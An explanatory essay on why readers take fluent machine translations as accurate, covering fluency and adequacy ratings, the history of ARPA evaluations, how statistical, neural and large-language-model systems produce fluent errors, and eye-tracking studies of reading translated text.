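# Why readers trust fluent but inaccurate machine translations

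## Fluency, adequacy and what a reader can judge

Translators use machine translation to speed up their work, but far more people use it to read things they otherwise could not. *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 99.97% of its users are not professionals. Someone who does not know the original language can tell whether a translation is fluent, but has no direct way to check whether it is accurate. Experiments suggest that many readers take fluency as a sign of accuracy.

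Researchers call the original text the source and its translation the target. A reference is a human translation used for comparison, and post-editing means correcting a machine translation by hand.

Reading well and being right can come apart in either direction. In a 2008 TED talk the filmmaker David Hoffman described a fire that destroyed his film negatives. One film, "Sputnik", survived because it was in another building. His words were: "Sputnik" was downtown, the negative. It wasn't touched. Human translators had put the talk into other languages, and Martindale, Duh and Carpuat (2021), in *Machine Translation Believability*, used machines to translate those versions back into English. Four of the results were these:

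| Machine translation | Adequacy | Believability |
|---|---|---|
| "Sputnik" was in the city center, the negative. It was not affected. | higher | higher |
| sputnik was downtown, didn't look, never touched. | higher | lower |
| "putnik" was an interactive film. | lower | higher |
| spaghetti, the nigerian was in the middle of the city, he didn't touch it. | lower | lower |

Adequacy, also called accuracy or fidelity, is how much of the source's meaning a translation conveys. The first two versions in the table keep the name of the film, its location and the fact that it came to no harm. Fluency is how well a translation reads as a text in the target language, judged without looking at the source. Believability is how likely a reader who cannot use the source thinks it is that the translation has the same meaning. Nobody would act on the spaghetti sentence. The line about an interactive film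 is dangerous because, apart from a missing letter, it is ordinary English and a reader has no reason to doubt it. A misleading translation is one that is fluent and believable but has the wrong meaning. (Some papers use the phrase "fluently inadequate".) The version with "didn't look, never touched" contains the right information, but a sensible reader may well disregard it.

Comprehensibility, how well a reader can understand a translation, is different from fluency. Popović (2020), in *Relations between comprehensibility and adequacy errors in machine translation output*, illustrates the difference with two sentences. "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", written by the linguist Noam Chomsky, is grammatical but makes no sense. "All these experiment was carry out this year" is ungrammatical but easy to understand. Neither property guarantees a correct meaning. One system in Popović's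 data translated "the mummy's ghost", from a film review, into Serbo-Croatian as the mother's ghost, because "mummy" can also mean mother. The result was fluent and easy to understand, so a reader could find the mistake only by comparing it with the English.

Fluency and believability also differ, though less often. The professional translators who rated sentences for Martindale and colleagues found "we need a human body. we should eat it." fluent but did not believe it, and they believed "there was a fire on 9 days ago" despite its incorrect English. Both judgments were correct, but the translators also disbelieved "I am the emperor of orange", which was an adequate translation.

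### Where the two ratings come from

The idea of scoring a translation separately for intelligibility and accuracy goes back at least to the 1960s. ALPAC (1966), a report by a committee that advised the US government on automatic language processing, includes an experiment by the psychologist John B. Carroll in which people rated randomly chosen sentences for intelligibility and fidelity. Carroll treated the two as independent in principle, so a translation could be highly intelligible but inaccurate. He thought a translation was likely to be accurate but hard to understand only when the original was itself hard to follow.

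The terms fluency and adequacy became standard through the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA), the US Defense Department's research agency. In the early 1990s, ARPA was funding three very different translation projects and needed a measure that would work for all of them. IBM's Candide translated French using statistics. Pangloss, from three universities, combined linguistic rules with stored knowledge to translate Spanish. Lingstat, from Dragon Systems, helped a person translate Japanese into English.

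ARPA's first machine translation evaluation, in 1992, included panels of professional translators who graded the output as if a human had translated it. White, O'Connell and O'Mara (1994), in *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies*, explain why the evaluators stopped using the panels. They could rarely find enough translators of each language who could spare a week or more, and those they found had trouble agreeing. The machines also made so many errors, of such unfamiliar kinds, that the evaluators had to alter the limits of the grading scheme, which defeated the purpose of borrowing a neutral scheme from outside.

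The method that replaced the panel of translators could use judges who worked only in English. In White, O'Connell and Carlson (1993), *Evaluation of Machine Translation*, nine English speakers tested it. To judge adequacy, they looked in the machine translation for the content of each bracketed fragment of a human translation. To judge fluency, they rated the machine translation sentence by sentence, with nothing to compare it to. The trial compared yes/no answers with three-point and five-point scales. The five-point scale distinguished systems best on adequacy, while the three-point scale was slightly better on fluency. The new method was also faster. With the five-point scales, raters spent about 11 minutes a passage on adequacy and four on fluency, compared with 26 minutes for the panel of translators.

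ARPA's 1993 evaluation rated fluency and adequacy on five-point scales. A five meant a perfectly formed English sentence or a completely represented meaning, and a one for adequacy meant that the meaning was absent or almost incomprehensible (White and O'Connell, 1994, *Evaluation in the ARPA Machine Translation Program*). In that year's results, reported with 1 as the top score, the statistical system Candide scored .580 for fluency and .670 for adequacy. Systran, an established commercial system that also translated French, scored .540 and .743. This is an early case of a statistical system writing slightly better English than a rival that conveyed more of the French, but eleven raters produced the figures, so the small gap in fluency deserves little weight.

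Raters who mark fluency and adequacy separately can still let one judgement influence the other. At first ARPA's raters judged the same passages for both qualities. White and colleagues worried that raters would favour a passage they remembered marking well for the other quality, so by August 1994 each rater saw different passages for each. The wording of the scales also blurs the distinction. A later fluency scale from the LDC, the Linguistic Data Consortium at the University of Pennsylvania, runs from "Flawless English" at five, through "Non-native English" in the middle, down to "Incomprehensible" at one. Its bottom mark is about understanding, while the marks above it are mostly about form. Chomsky's sentence has no obvious place on such a scale. Many studies of fluency mix form and understanding in the same way, which matters when two of them seem to disagree.

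### Judging without the source

A reader who has only the translation can judge its fluency and comprehensibility from the text itself. Believability is by definition this reader's judgement. But the reader cannot judge adequacy without either the source text and the ability to read it, or a correct translation to compare with the machine's.

The ARPA method can hide this point because its adequacy raters knew no French or Spanish. They could judge adequacy only because someone who knew the language had already translated the passage, so the reliability of their marks depended on that translation. White and colleagues suspected that using novice translators for the comparison texts caused some of the scatter in their 1993 trial. Evaluators still judge adequacy with either the source or a reference translation. Vintar and Repar, in *Human Evaluation of Machine Translations by Semi-Professionals*,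 describe judgements by translators who see the source and by monolingual speakers who see a reference. Popović's annotators first read only the translation and marked everything they found hard to understand. About two weeks later, they compared it with the English and marked the errors of meaning. Someone reading a translated message on a phone is in the same position as those annotators in the first round, but has no later chance to compare it with the source.

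A reader who cannot check the source text can only guess whether a translation is adequate. Martindale and colleagues describe believability as the reader's prediction of adequacy, based on grammar, context and knowledge of what people are likely to say. This guess can be a good one. In their example, a Facebook user finds the phrase "blowing a little more cow" odd in a translation from Chinese and asks the author, who explains that it is an idiom for bragging. The user noticed the error because it produced nonsense. If the system had chosen a wrong but plausible verb, the user would have had no reason to ask. Readers without help therefore catch the errors that make the translation read oddly, and whether an error does this has no fixed relation to how much harm it causes.

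Readers often disagree even on the judgements they can make. In Popović's *On nature and causes of observed MT errors*, evaluators had to look at the source when marking adequacy errors and could not look at it when marking comprehension errors. Their agreement was 0.61 for adequacy and 0.51 for comprehension, on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give. Vintar and Repar had pairs of master's students in translation score fluency and adequacy from zero to three, and the pairs' agreement on a similar measure mostly fell between 0.20 and 0.50.

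### Direct assessment

Part of the noise comes from people using a scale differently. One rater gives 80 to anything passable, and another keeps 80 for sentences she could have written herself. Direct assessment, which Yvette Graham and colleagues proposed in 2013, deals with this in two steps. Raters score each translation on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers then convert every score into a z-score:

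z = (score − rater's mean) / rater's standard deviation

The mean is the average of all the scores this rater gave, and the standard deviation measures how widely they spread around it. Suppose that rater A has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 10, while rater B has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20. A gives a sentence 70 and B gives the same sentence 60, so A's raw score is higher. But A's z-score is (70 − 80) / 10 = −1 and B's is (60 − 50) / 20 = +0.5, so the sentence is poor by A's standards and a little above average by B's. The researchers average the two z-scores, which gives −0.25.

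Martindale and colleagues applied this procedure to all three qualities. Raters first scored fluency and believability from the English alone, reading the sentences in the order of the original talk so that they had some context. They then saw the source and scored adequacy. For believability, they rated their agreement with a statement that, although they had not seen the source, the translation probably matched it in meaning. A sentence counted as fluent, believable or adequate if its average z-score for that quality was positive.

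A z-score is relative, so "adequate" in such a study means better than the rater's average for that batch. Even a batch of bad translations would contain some above the average, so the percentage of "adequate" sentences from direct assessment does not show what percentage are correct. The correction also assumes that raters saw comparable material. If one rater got better sentences than the others, subtracting that rater's mean removes a real difference. The correction works best when each rater scores many items.

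### Trust, confidence and reliance

Ratings of a translation do not show what people do with it. Trust, confidence and reliance describe how people respond to a translation, though everyday speech uses the words interchangeably. Trust is how well a person expects a system to perform. Confidence, in these studies, is how sure a person is of their own decision. Reliance is acting on the output, and over-reliance is acting on output that is wrong.

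Xiao and colleagues measured all of them in one experiment with 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington, D.C. Each visitor helped a fictional Spanish speaker find a lost item. On every turn the visitor saw a Spanish message with an English translation, marked the translation as correct, unclear or problematic, and chose which of two pictures showed the place in the message. This choice measured reliance. One Spanish message meant that the speaker had stepped on letters and signs in many languages, but the English read "Write letters and signs of many languages." One picture showed a floor covered in characters and the other a wall of handwritten sticky notes, so a visitor who followed the English would pick the wall. After choosing, visitors rated their confidence in the choice on a five-point scale. At the end they rated, also on five points, how willing they would be to use the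 system again, which measured trust.

Each measure has limits. A visitor who guesses between two pictures is right half the time, so a single correct choice is weak evidence that anyone noticed an error. The visitors also had to choose one, so they may have relied on a translation without trusting it much. And because the Spanish was on the screen, anyone who knew a little of it could use it to judge quality, so the quality marks don't measure believability alone.

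Psychologists also use the term "processing fluency" for how effortless a text feels to read. This is a feeling in the reader, so calling it "processing ease" helps avoid confusion with the fluency of a translation, which is a quality of the text.

### Three kinds of system

The systems in these studies span three decades, so the date of an experiment often determines which kind its readers saw. Statistical systems, the usual kind until about 2016, learned from large collections of translated text which phrases tend to correspond, and built translations from those phrases. One of them, Candide, learned from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament in French and English. Neural systems, which replaced statistical ones, use a single neural network, trained on pairs of translated sentences, that takes in the source and produces the translation word by word. Large language models are also neural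 networks, but they are trained mostly to predict the next word in enormous amounts of general text, and they translate when a user asks them to.

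## How systems come to write fluent sentences that are wrong

The mistakes of a statistical system often showed on the page. Such a system relied on two models that its developers trained separately. The translation model was a long table of source phrases, each with the target phrases that had matched it in translated texts and a probability for every match. The language model came from text in the target language alone and estimated how likely a string of words was as ordinary prose. For a source sentence x, the system searched for the translation y that made this product as large as possible:

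p(x|y) × p(y)

The first factor, from the translation model, is high when y accounts well for the source, and the second, from the language model, is high when y reads like normal text. Working systems weighted the two factors and added others, but they still used separate models to score fidelity to the source and fluency.

The system translated the source one phrase at a time, choosing a phrase, writing one of its translations from the table and marking it as done, until none remained. Nearly every source phrase therefore produced something in the output, even if it was wrong or in the wrong place. When the table had no entry for a word, systems commonly copied the source word unchanged. The language model used only the previous few words as context, so the joins between phrases were often clumsy.

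*Identifying Fluently Inadequate Output in Neural and Statistical Machine Translation* (Martindale, Carpuat and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from a TED talk, in which systems translated a Farsi version of the phrase "get smarter incentives" back into English. One statistical system produced "terry", a word still in Farsi script, and "have motives", in that order. One neural system produced "there's a lot of gamers". Both translations are useless, but a reader who knows no Farsi would see a problem only in the first.

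### One next-word choice

A neural system makes no division between translation model and language model. It treats a translation as a series of next-word choices and multiplies their probabilities:

p(y|x) = ∏ p(y_t | y_1…y_{t−1}, x)

In this formula y_t is the word at position t, and ∏ means that the factors for all positions are multiplied together. At each step the decoder, the part of the network that chooses the words, uses the source x and the target words it has already written to assign a probability to every possible next word. (Real systems use pieces of words, but this doesn't affect the argument.) The decoder keeps no table of phrases and no record of which parts of the source it has covered.

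Suppose a system is translating the German sentence "Er trinkt seinen Kaffee mit Salz" ("He drinks his coffee with salt") and has so far written "He drinks his coffee with". Bayes's rule, a basic result in probability, splits the decoder's probability for each possible next word into two factors, much like those of the statistical system. The first is how likely the word is after these English words, whatever the German. The second is how well the word fits the German. Multiplying the two and rescaling the results to add up to 100% gives that probability. The numbers below are invented, and the table shows only three of the possible words.

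| Next word | Likely after the English so far | Fit to the German, "Salz" well learnt | Result | Fit to the German, "Salz" poorly learnt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| salt | 0.002 | 0.9 | 82% | 0.3 | 7% |
| milk | 0.5 | 0.0005 | 11% | 0.01 | 58% |
| sugar | 0.3 | 0.0005 | 7% | 0.01 | 35% |

In English text, "milk" is 250 times as likely as "salt" in this position (0.5 against 0.002). If the system has learnt the German word well, "salt" fits the source 1,800 times better than "milk", which is enough to outweigh that difference. If it has learnt the word poorly, "salt" fits only 30 times better, and the system writes "milk". The result is a natural English sentence about someone who takes milk in his coffee. No real system would mistranslate a word as common as "Salz", but this can easily happen with a rare plant name or a piece of dialect.

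A statistical system with the same gap would have failed differently. Its table might have listed "salt", "salts" or "salty" for the German word, or nothing at all, but not "milk", and the language model could only choose from the listed options.

Errors in a neural system can also spread. Once the system has written "milk", that word becomes part of the context, so "and sugar" is a likely continuation even though the German doesn't mention sugar. Training makes this more likely, because developers usually train a decoder to predict each word of a human translation from the human's own preceding words, which are nearly always right. In use, the decoder has to continue from its own words, and it has had little practice with wrong ones.

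A large language model processes the user's request, the source and the translation so far as one continuous text, rather than taking the source as a separate input, and gives a probability to whatever could come next. The general text that such models learn from contains far more English than most other languages. For a translation into English, the second column of the table therefore draws on an enormous amount of text, while the fit to the source may draw on very little. A large model can also keep a long passage consistent, so a wrong guess early on may shape everything that follows without producing a contradiction a reader could spot.

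### How often it happened in 2019

To count such errors in thousands of sentences, Martindale and colleagues needed a rule that a computer could apply. They counted a machine translation h as fluently inadequate, given a reference r, when it met two conditions:

fluency(h) > τ_f and adequacy(h, r) < τ_a

The two τ's are thresholds. The fluency score comes from research on judging whether sentences are grammatical. A language model gives each word two probabilities: p5, based on the four words before it, and p1, which ignores the context. The word's score is −log p5 / log p1. A word scores −1 if the context makes it no more likely, and close to 0 if the context makes it almost certain. The sentence's score is the average over the middle half of its words, so that one strange name does not determine the result. The researchers built the language model from the English side of the translation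 system's own training data because they expected the worst output to depend more on that data than on the source text. They set the threshold so that 90% of human reference sentences would pass as fluent.

For adequacy they combined two measures and flagged a translation only if it failed both. BLEU, a standard automatic score, counts the word sequences that a translation shares with the reference, so it marks down a correct translation that uses other words. The second measure, bag-of-vectors sentence similarity, was new. It turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for words of related meaning, then groups similar words into clusters and counts the clusters. With I(S) for the number of clusters in the system's sentence, I(R) for the reference and I(S∪R) for the words of both together, the similarity is

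(I(S) + I(R) − I(S∪R)) / I(S∪R)

If each sentence has five clusters and the pooled words form six, the similarity is (5 + 5 − 6) / 6, or about 0.67. If the sentences have nothing in common, the pooled words form ten clusters and the similarity is zero. To set the thresholds, the researchers paired reference sentences at random, treated one of each pair as a translation of the other, and chose the cut-off that marked 99% of these false translations as inadequate.

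They applied the rule to 36 systems that translated TED talks into English from Arabic, Chinese, Farsi, German, Korean and Russian. For each language they built three statistical and three neural systems: one trained on general text such as film subtitles, one on TED talks only, and one that used both. All were tested on the same 1,982 segments. One segment in the Chinese test literally means "Crow parents also teach their children these kinds of skills", and the six systems translated it like this:

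| Training text | Statistical | Neural |
|---|---|---|
| General | parents also teach their children the skills like this ? | i'm afraid i'm not going to have to go to bed. |
| TED talks only | parents crow can also teach our kids that the skills that . | and the crow parents taught their kids like this. |
| Both | the parents teach their children such skills . | and their parents also taught their children how to do it. |

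The sentence about going to bed has no connection with crows, parents or teaching, but it does sound like film dialogue. Subtitles made up 11 million of the roughly 36 million segments in that system's training data, so the preceding-words effect is a plausible explanation. This neural system still had a slightly higher BLEU score over the whole test than its statistical counterpart, 15.9 against 14.8, although its failures were harder to see.

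The same Chinese system had the highest rate of flagged segments among the 36, but its rate was still under 2%, or fewer than 40 segments. The neural systems had higher rates than the statistical ones throughout, even when BLEU scores were similar. When the neural systems had been trained only on general text, the rates were highest for Chinese and Korean, the two languages least like English. Further training on TED talks reduced the errors, much more for Chinese than for Korean.

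The researchers thought they were probably counting too many errors, because their fluency score was generous. A check against human ratings from 2016 supports this. Of the sentences that the score called fluent, people rated 61% as fluent, but they also rated 57% of all the sentences as fluent, so calling every sentence fluent would have been almost as accurate. The adequacy test, however, can miss errors. Its bag-of-vectors similarity ignores word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" match perfectly, and a missing "not" barely changes the score. The rule catches translations that are about as far from the reference as a random sentence would be. The 2% is therefore closer to a rate of wholesale invention than to a rate of misleading translations, which is one reason it cannot be compared directly with rates based on human judgement.

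### Strong systems translating out of English

Neural systems have improved greatly since 2019, and for some languages they now seem weaker on fluency than on accuracy, the reverse of the old worry. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), Popov, Negodin and colleagues asked 13 professional translators to rate Russian translations of English texts, both taken from WMT24, the 2024 round of an annual competition for translation systems. The translators scored the seven top systems and the competition's human reference translation separately for accuracy and fluency, each from 1 to 100.

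| Translation | Accuracy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Dubformer | 83.65 | 84.08 |
| Claude-3.5 | 82.39 | 78.80 |
| Human reference | 80.81 | 87.08 |
| GPT-4 | 78.12 | 74.81 |
| Unbabel-Tower70B | 76.06 | 81.05 |
| Yandex | 73.87 | 82.82 |
| ONLINE-G | 71.48 | 77.26 |
| Llama3-70B | 71.36 | 68.98 |

Two of the seven systems beat the human translation on accuracy, but none beat it on fluency, which a Russian reader can judge without help.

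The translators worked more carefully than the competition's own raters, spending a median of 6.3 minutes on each version of a paragraph instead of 34 seconds, and they marked about seven times as many errors. Still, the lead in accuracy is only two or three points over a single human translation, in one language pair. Most of the researchers work at Yandex, which had a system in the comparison, but that system came sixth for accuracy, which hardly suggests favouritism. A system that beats the human translation can still make mistakes. Across the eight versions, the translators marked an average of 1.56 errors of meaning per paragraph, and they rated these as more severe than errors of form. The systems date from 2024, so newer ones may do better on both counts.

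Medical experts found no such gap between fluency and accuracy. In *HealMed*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) built a medical test for language models by machine-translating 1,000 English examples into eight languages. Two experts who knew English and the target language rated every translation out of five, and the averages were 4.72 for accuracy and 4.71 for fluency. In Chinese, accuracy scored 0.22 higher than fluency, the widest gap in either direction. In Thai, Swahili and Zulu, the three languages with the least digital text, fluency scored 0.07 or 0.08 higher than accuracy. Those differences are tiny, but they are in the direction that the next-word mechanism would suggest.

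A set of translations can average high marks and still contain a few dangerous sentences. The same experts also gave both marks at one sitting, so one mark may have affected the other, a problem ARPA's evaluators had already tried to avoid in 1994. *HealMed* gives little information about which systems earn such marks. It took seven of its eight translations from an existing collection and names the translating model only for Thai, GPT-5.5.

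### Weak knowledge of the source

Both of those studies translate out of English, the language that large models handle best. The studies that find fluent falsehoods translate into English from languages that the models handle poorly. The table of invented probabilities suggests why this could matter. A model that interprets the source well but writes the target language less naturally will produce accurate, slightly awkward text, whereas one with the opposite balance will produce good English that is partly made up. No study here tested the same models in both directions, so this remains an inference from separate experiments.

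For *ELR-1000*, Joshi, Gogoi and colleagues (2025) collected 1,060 recipes from speakers of ten languages in eastern India, including Bodo, Santhali and Khasi, and had six large language models translate some of them into English. Across nearly all the models and languages, the translations scored higher for fluency and comprehensibility than for adequacy. The researchers call this "fluent falsehood". For Bodo and Kaman Mishmi, the hardest languages, the models invented whole recipes. They changed the silkworms in Bodo dishes to mushrooms or ordinary meat. They also repeatedly translated the ingredient "jhingi" as prawns or shrimp, and may have taken that meaning from Hindi, a better-known language in which "jhinga" means prawn.

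One cook's recipe was for star fruit and fish curry. With no background information, Google's Gemini translated it as a dish of bamboo shoot and fish. Its list of utensils left out the cook's mortar and pestle and added a cutting board and a gas stove. An English recipe might well include those additions, so the list would not strike an English reader as odd. The researchers then gave the models notes on the language and its speakers, some sample translations and instructions about preserving cultural detail. Gemini's translation now included the star fruit and the mortar and pestle, but it still listed a chopping board, which, according to Joshi and colleagues, is almost never found in these kitchens. Context improved every model's scores, and Mistral's rose from 1 out of 5 to at least 4.

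Only three recipes per language had human translations, so the comparison rests on about thirty recipes. Other language models scored the machine translations against the human ones, with people checking a sample, and a Google model was among both the translators and the judges. The ratings are therefore rough, but anyone can confirm the silkworm and star fruit errors by reading the human version.

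In *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language*, Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini translate ten passages from each of two works by the ancient Greek physician Galen, making 60 translations in all. One work explains his theory of bodily mixtures and already had two English translations. The other is a collection of drug recipes that had never been translated into English. At least two specialists marked every error and agreed on its severity. A perfect passage scored 100, and each minor, major or critical error per hundred words lowered the score by 1, 5 or 25 points.

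The 30 translations of the theoretical work averaged 95.2 and contained five critical errors. The translations of the drug recipes averaged 79.9 and contained 57 critical errors. Two passages full of names for minerals and plants accounted for much of the difference. ChatGPT made 13 critical errors on one of them and scored zero, while Claude scored 21.8 and Gemini 65.8. Without those two passages, the average for the drug recipes rose to 91.4.

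The two passages had more rare vocabulary than the others. More than 40% of their words appeared fewer than 50 times, or not at all, in a ten-million-word collection of ancient Greek. The share was no higher than 24% in any other passage. Across the ten drug passages, the share of rare words and the quality score had a correlation of −0.97, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. That figure depends heavily on the two bad passages, and without them it falls to −0.71 on only eight points. Still, the specialists found that many of the mistranslated terms have clear English equivalents that a human expert would know. The models lacked the vocabulary, as with the poorly learnt "Salz".

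Zainaldin and colleagues found serious errors of meaning and warn non-experts that fluent output can hide such errors, but they did not measure how fluent the translations were. Automatic scores did not reveal the errors. COMET, a widely used metric trained on human quality ratings, gave 73.3 out of 100 to the ChatGPT passage that had scored zero, compared with an average of 76.3 for the whole drug book.

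Metzger, Phophichit and Dhammahaso (2026), in *From Outliers to Errors*, come closer to separating fluency from accuracy. Four language models from 2026 translated 1,700 passages of the Pali Canon, the scriptures of Theravada Buddhism, for which three respected English translations exist. The researchers measured how far each machine translation was from the average of the three human ones, and compared that with how far the human translations were from the same average. A panel of three other language models then judged the 1,203 machine translations that were more than one and a half times as far from the average as the human ones.

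The panel found 169 major errors, meaning errors that would materially mislead someone relying on the English. The largest group was 52 omissions, followed by 35 mistakes in doctrinal terms. Another 22 errors confused who did what to whom. Only one of the 169 was mainly a problem of grammar or fluency. Each error got a single label, so some of the others may also have involved bad English.

One of the 22 comes from a poem about Māra, the tempter who tries to distract the Buddha. Māra's daughters ask him why he is sad, and promise to catch the man who troubles him in a snare of lust and bring that man under Māra's power. In the machine translation, they tell their father "we will bind you with the snare of lust" and "you will be under our control". The English is clear and demons might say such a thing, but the promise to help Māra has become a threat against him.

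The Pali study also found that distance from the reference, which the 2019 method treated as a sign of error, often reflected a valid choice of different words. The panel judged 865 of the 1,203 outlying versions to be valid translations. Even among the 124 most distant, about a third were acceptable. On a sample that one of the researchers had judged, the panel found two-thirds of the major errors, and two-thirds of its major-error verdicts were right. Grok 4.3 accounted for 116 of the major errors, most of the total, and GPT-5.5 for nine. These counts are minimums because the panel did not examine translations close to the human versions.

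### Why better fluency can cost accuracy

Ignorance of the source explains invented recipes, but not why strong systems and human translators rank differently for accuracy than for fluency. In the Russian study, GPT-4 ranked fourth for accuracy and seventh for fluency, while Yandex's system ranked sixth for accuracy and third for fluency. The human translator ranked third for accuracy and first for fluency. These differences may be partly because the two aims conflict.

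Translators know the conflict well, since a version that keeps every detail can be stiff. Yet when people rate many translations, those with high marks for accuracy mostly have high marks for fluency too, perhaps partly because raters favour fluent text. Lim and colleagues argue in *Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation* (2024) that both observations are correct. Simpson's paradox is a pattern that holds within each group but reverses when the groups are combined. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an easy sentence has two translations, one scoring 95 for accuracy and 90 for fluency and the other 90 and 95. A hard sentence also has two, scoring 60 and 50, and 50 and 60. Across all four translations, accuracy and fluency rise together because both translations of the easy sentence score higher on both measures. But for each sentence, the more accurate translation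 is the less fluent one.

The formula behind statistical translation systems shows how fluent errors can arise. By Bayes's rule, the probability of a translation given the source, p(y|x), is proportional to p(x|y) × p(y), where p(x|y) measures how well the translation fits the source and p(y) measures how likely the text is in its own language. If a system rates two translations of a sentence as equally probable, but p(y) is ten times as high for one, then p(x|y) for that one must be a tenth as high. A system that picks the more natural of the two therefore picks the one that fits the source less well.

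Flamich and colleagues reach a related conclusion in a 2025 paper, *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score*. They use information theory to prove that there is a trade-off between accuracy and naturalness, and illustrate it with the systems entered in WMT24. Their account also explains why developers often find that tuning a system for an accuracy measure such as BLEU makes its output more natural at first, but less natural if the tuning goes too far. They recommend plotting systems by accuracy and naturalness instead of ranking them by one number. Popov and colleagues cite them in arguing against single scores.

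The trade-off between accuracy and fluency matters most for systems that already handle both languages well, because they can improve one only at the expense of the other. A model that translates "silkworms" as "mushrooms" can improve both by learning the source language better. For example, training the 2019 systems on TED talks raised their BLEU scores and made them invent sentences less often.

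Readers face the same paradox but can't see the groups. Across many texts, fluent translations tend to be accurate, so readers who judge by fluency will often be right. But of two translations of the same sentence, the more fluent one may well be less accurate.

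## Reading ease: what eye-tracking shows and why ease is taken for truth

Readers who cannot compare a translation with its source might still notice mistakes that make the text harder to read. Eye-tracking studies of people reading machine translations have found that errors that damage the target text do slow readers down, though often only a little. A smooth sentence with the wrong meaning is more worrying because it may not slow them down at all. Psychologists have also found that people judge statements as truer when they are easier to process, so a smooth mistranslation might be convincing as well as hard to notice.

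### What an eye-tracker records

An eye-tracker shines infrared light on the eyes and uses the reflection to work out where on the screen a person is looking. Some models do this 2,000 times a second. A reader's eyes stop for about 200 to 250 milliseconds (a fixation), jump seven to nine letters ahead (a saccade) and stop again. A saccade takes about 30 milliseconds, and the reader sees almost nothing during it, so people take in the text during fixations. A jump back to earlier text is called a regression.

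Researchers add up the fixations in several ways. Suppose a reader looks at a word for 220 milliseconds, goes back to the word before it for 180, returns for 250 and then moves on. The usual measures for the word would be these:

| Measure | What it adds up | Example |
|---|---|---|
| First fixation duration | the first stop on the word | 220 ms |
| Gaze duration | all stops on the word before the eyes first leave it | 220 ms |
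| Total reading time | all stops on the word, including later returns | 470 ms |
| Go-past time | all stops from the first one on the word until the eyes move past it, including stops on earlier words | 650 ms |

Using these numbers to measure effort assumes that the mind is working on a word while the eye rests on it, which is called the eye-mind hypothesis. Decades of reading research support a close link between the two. As a text gets harder, readers fixate for longer, make shorter jumps and go back more often. They spend less time on words that are common or predictable from context, and skip many of them.

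Looking time depends on more than difficulty, however. Readers linger on passages they enjoy, and people who understand a text well sometimes look at it longer than people who don't. Some readers may look at a text only briefly because they have given up on it.

### Errors that slow readers down

Doherty, O'Brien and Carl (2010), in *Eye Tracking as an Automatic MT Evaluation Technique*, were among the first to try the method on machine translation. They used 50 French sentences that a rule-based system had translated from English documentation for antivirus software. Rule-based systems, which predate statistical ones, work from dictionaries and hand-written grammar rules. Four judges in an earlier project had rated 25 of the sentences among the best and 25 among the worst. Ten French students in Dublin read all 50, one at a time, expecting questions about them afterwards.

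On average, the students looked at bad sentences for 7.4 seconds and good ones for 5.1, or 45% longer for the bad ones. They made more fixations on the bad sentences, but the fixations were not clearly longer. Their pupils, which often widen during mental effort, showed no consistent difference either. Looking time did not reliably distinguish individual bad sentences from good ones, since eight of the 23 sentences that took more than the average time per character were good. Three students with a background in languages or translation took the longest, and they seem to have paid more attention to grammar and spelling. The experiment used only very good and very bad translations, and everyone read the sentences in the same order.

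Stymne, Danielsson and colleagues (2012) used whole texts in *Eye Tracking as a Tool for Machine Translation Error Analysis* because people rarely read isolated sentences. Three statistical systems translated four short European Parliament texts from English into Swedish, and the parliament's own Swedish version served as the human translation. Each of 33 students read one text from each system and one human translation, but only 22 students produced usable eye data. Two of the researchers had compared the machine output with the English and marked the errors. They drew boxes on the screen around the errors and some correct words.

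The students looked at an error for 1,418 milliseconds on average, 42% longer than the 998 they spent on correct words, and made 3.3 fixations on an error compared with 2.5 on correct words. The researchers call both differences significant, but the test statistic they report for fixations, 0.58, is far too small for that, so either the number is a misprint or the difference could be chance. They also did not adjust for box size, and a longer box takes longer to read whether or not it contains an error.

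Students looked longest at errors in word order, then at incorrect and missing words, and least at English words that the system had left untranslated, which they could all understand. Swedish readers can spot wrong word order without seeing the English source. Across whole texts, neither looking time nor the number of fixations differed significantly between the human and machine versions.

*Quality Assessment of Machine Translation Output* (Kasperavičienė, Motiejūnienė and Patašienė, 2020) reports an eye-tracking study in which 14 staff members at a Lithuanian university read a 179-word news item about vaccines, translated from English by Google's neural system. The researchers divided the text into 58 segments of three to five words, 12 of which contained an error. On average, readers spent 24% longer on segments with errors than on the others (1.83 seconds against 1.48) and made 23% more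 fixations on them. The paper gives these times in milliseconds, which must be a mistake, because two milliseconds is too short to read three words. The times it lists for the 12 individual errors average about 2.0 seconds rather than 1.83, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

Readers looked longest, for 2.7 seconds, at a segment where the system had repeated a word. The paper's example of this type of error is a Lithuanian version of "clinical clinical trials". Readers looked least at "CDC", an abbreviation the system had left in English, perhaps because they could guess it was some organisation and did not care which.

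In these three experiments, the extra time that errors took fell from 45% to 42% to 24% as the systems went from rule-based to statistical to neural. This is consistent with newer systems making smoother mistakes, but it does not establish a trend, because the experiments used different languages and readers, and one measured whole sentences, another boxed words and the third short segments.

### A novel, a short story and a set of menus

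For *GECO-MT*, Colman, Fonteyne and colleagues (2022) collected the largest set of data on how people read neural machine translation. Twenty Dutch-speaking language students read the whole of Agatha Christie's *The Mysterious Affair at Styles* in four sessions of about two and a half hours each. They alternated between the published Dutch translation and one that Google's neural system had produced in 2019, switching after each quarter of the book. Half started with the human version. The researchers did not tell them that a machine had translated part of the book. An earlier analysis had found at least one error in 66.1% of the machine-translated sentences.

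With so many errors, one might expect readers to struggle, but their reading times for individual words differed little:

| Measure | Human translation | Machine translation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fixation duration | 215 ms | 218 ms | 1.5% |
| Gaze duration | 225 ms | 229 ms | 1.9% |
| Total reading time | 234 ms | 240 ms | 2.7% |
| Go-past time | 275 ms | 294 ms | 6.7% |

The difference is smallest when readers first look at a word and largest in the measure that includes going back. Readers seem to have recognised the machine's words about as easily as the human translator's, but had more trouble fitting them into the sentence. They took an average of 21.7 seconds to read a paragraph of the machine translation and 20.8 seconds for the human one. The machine's version of the book was also about 3% shorter, so the gap per word is nearer 7%.

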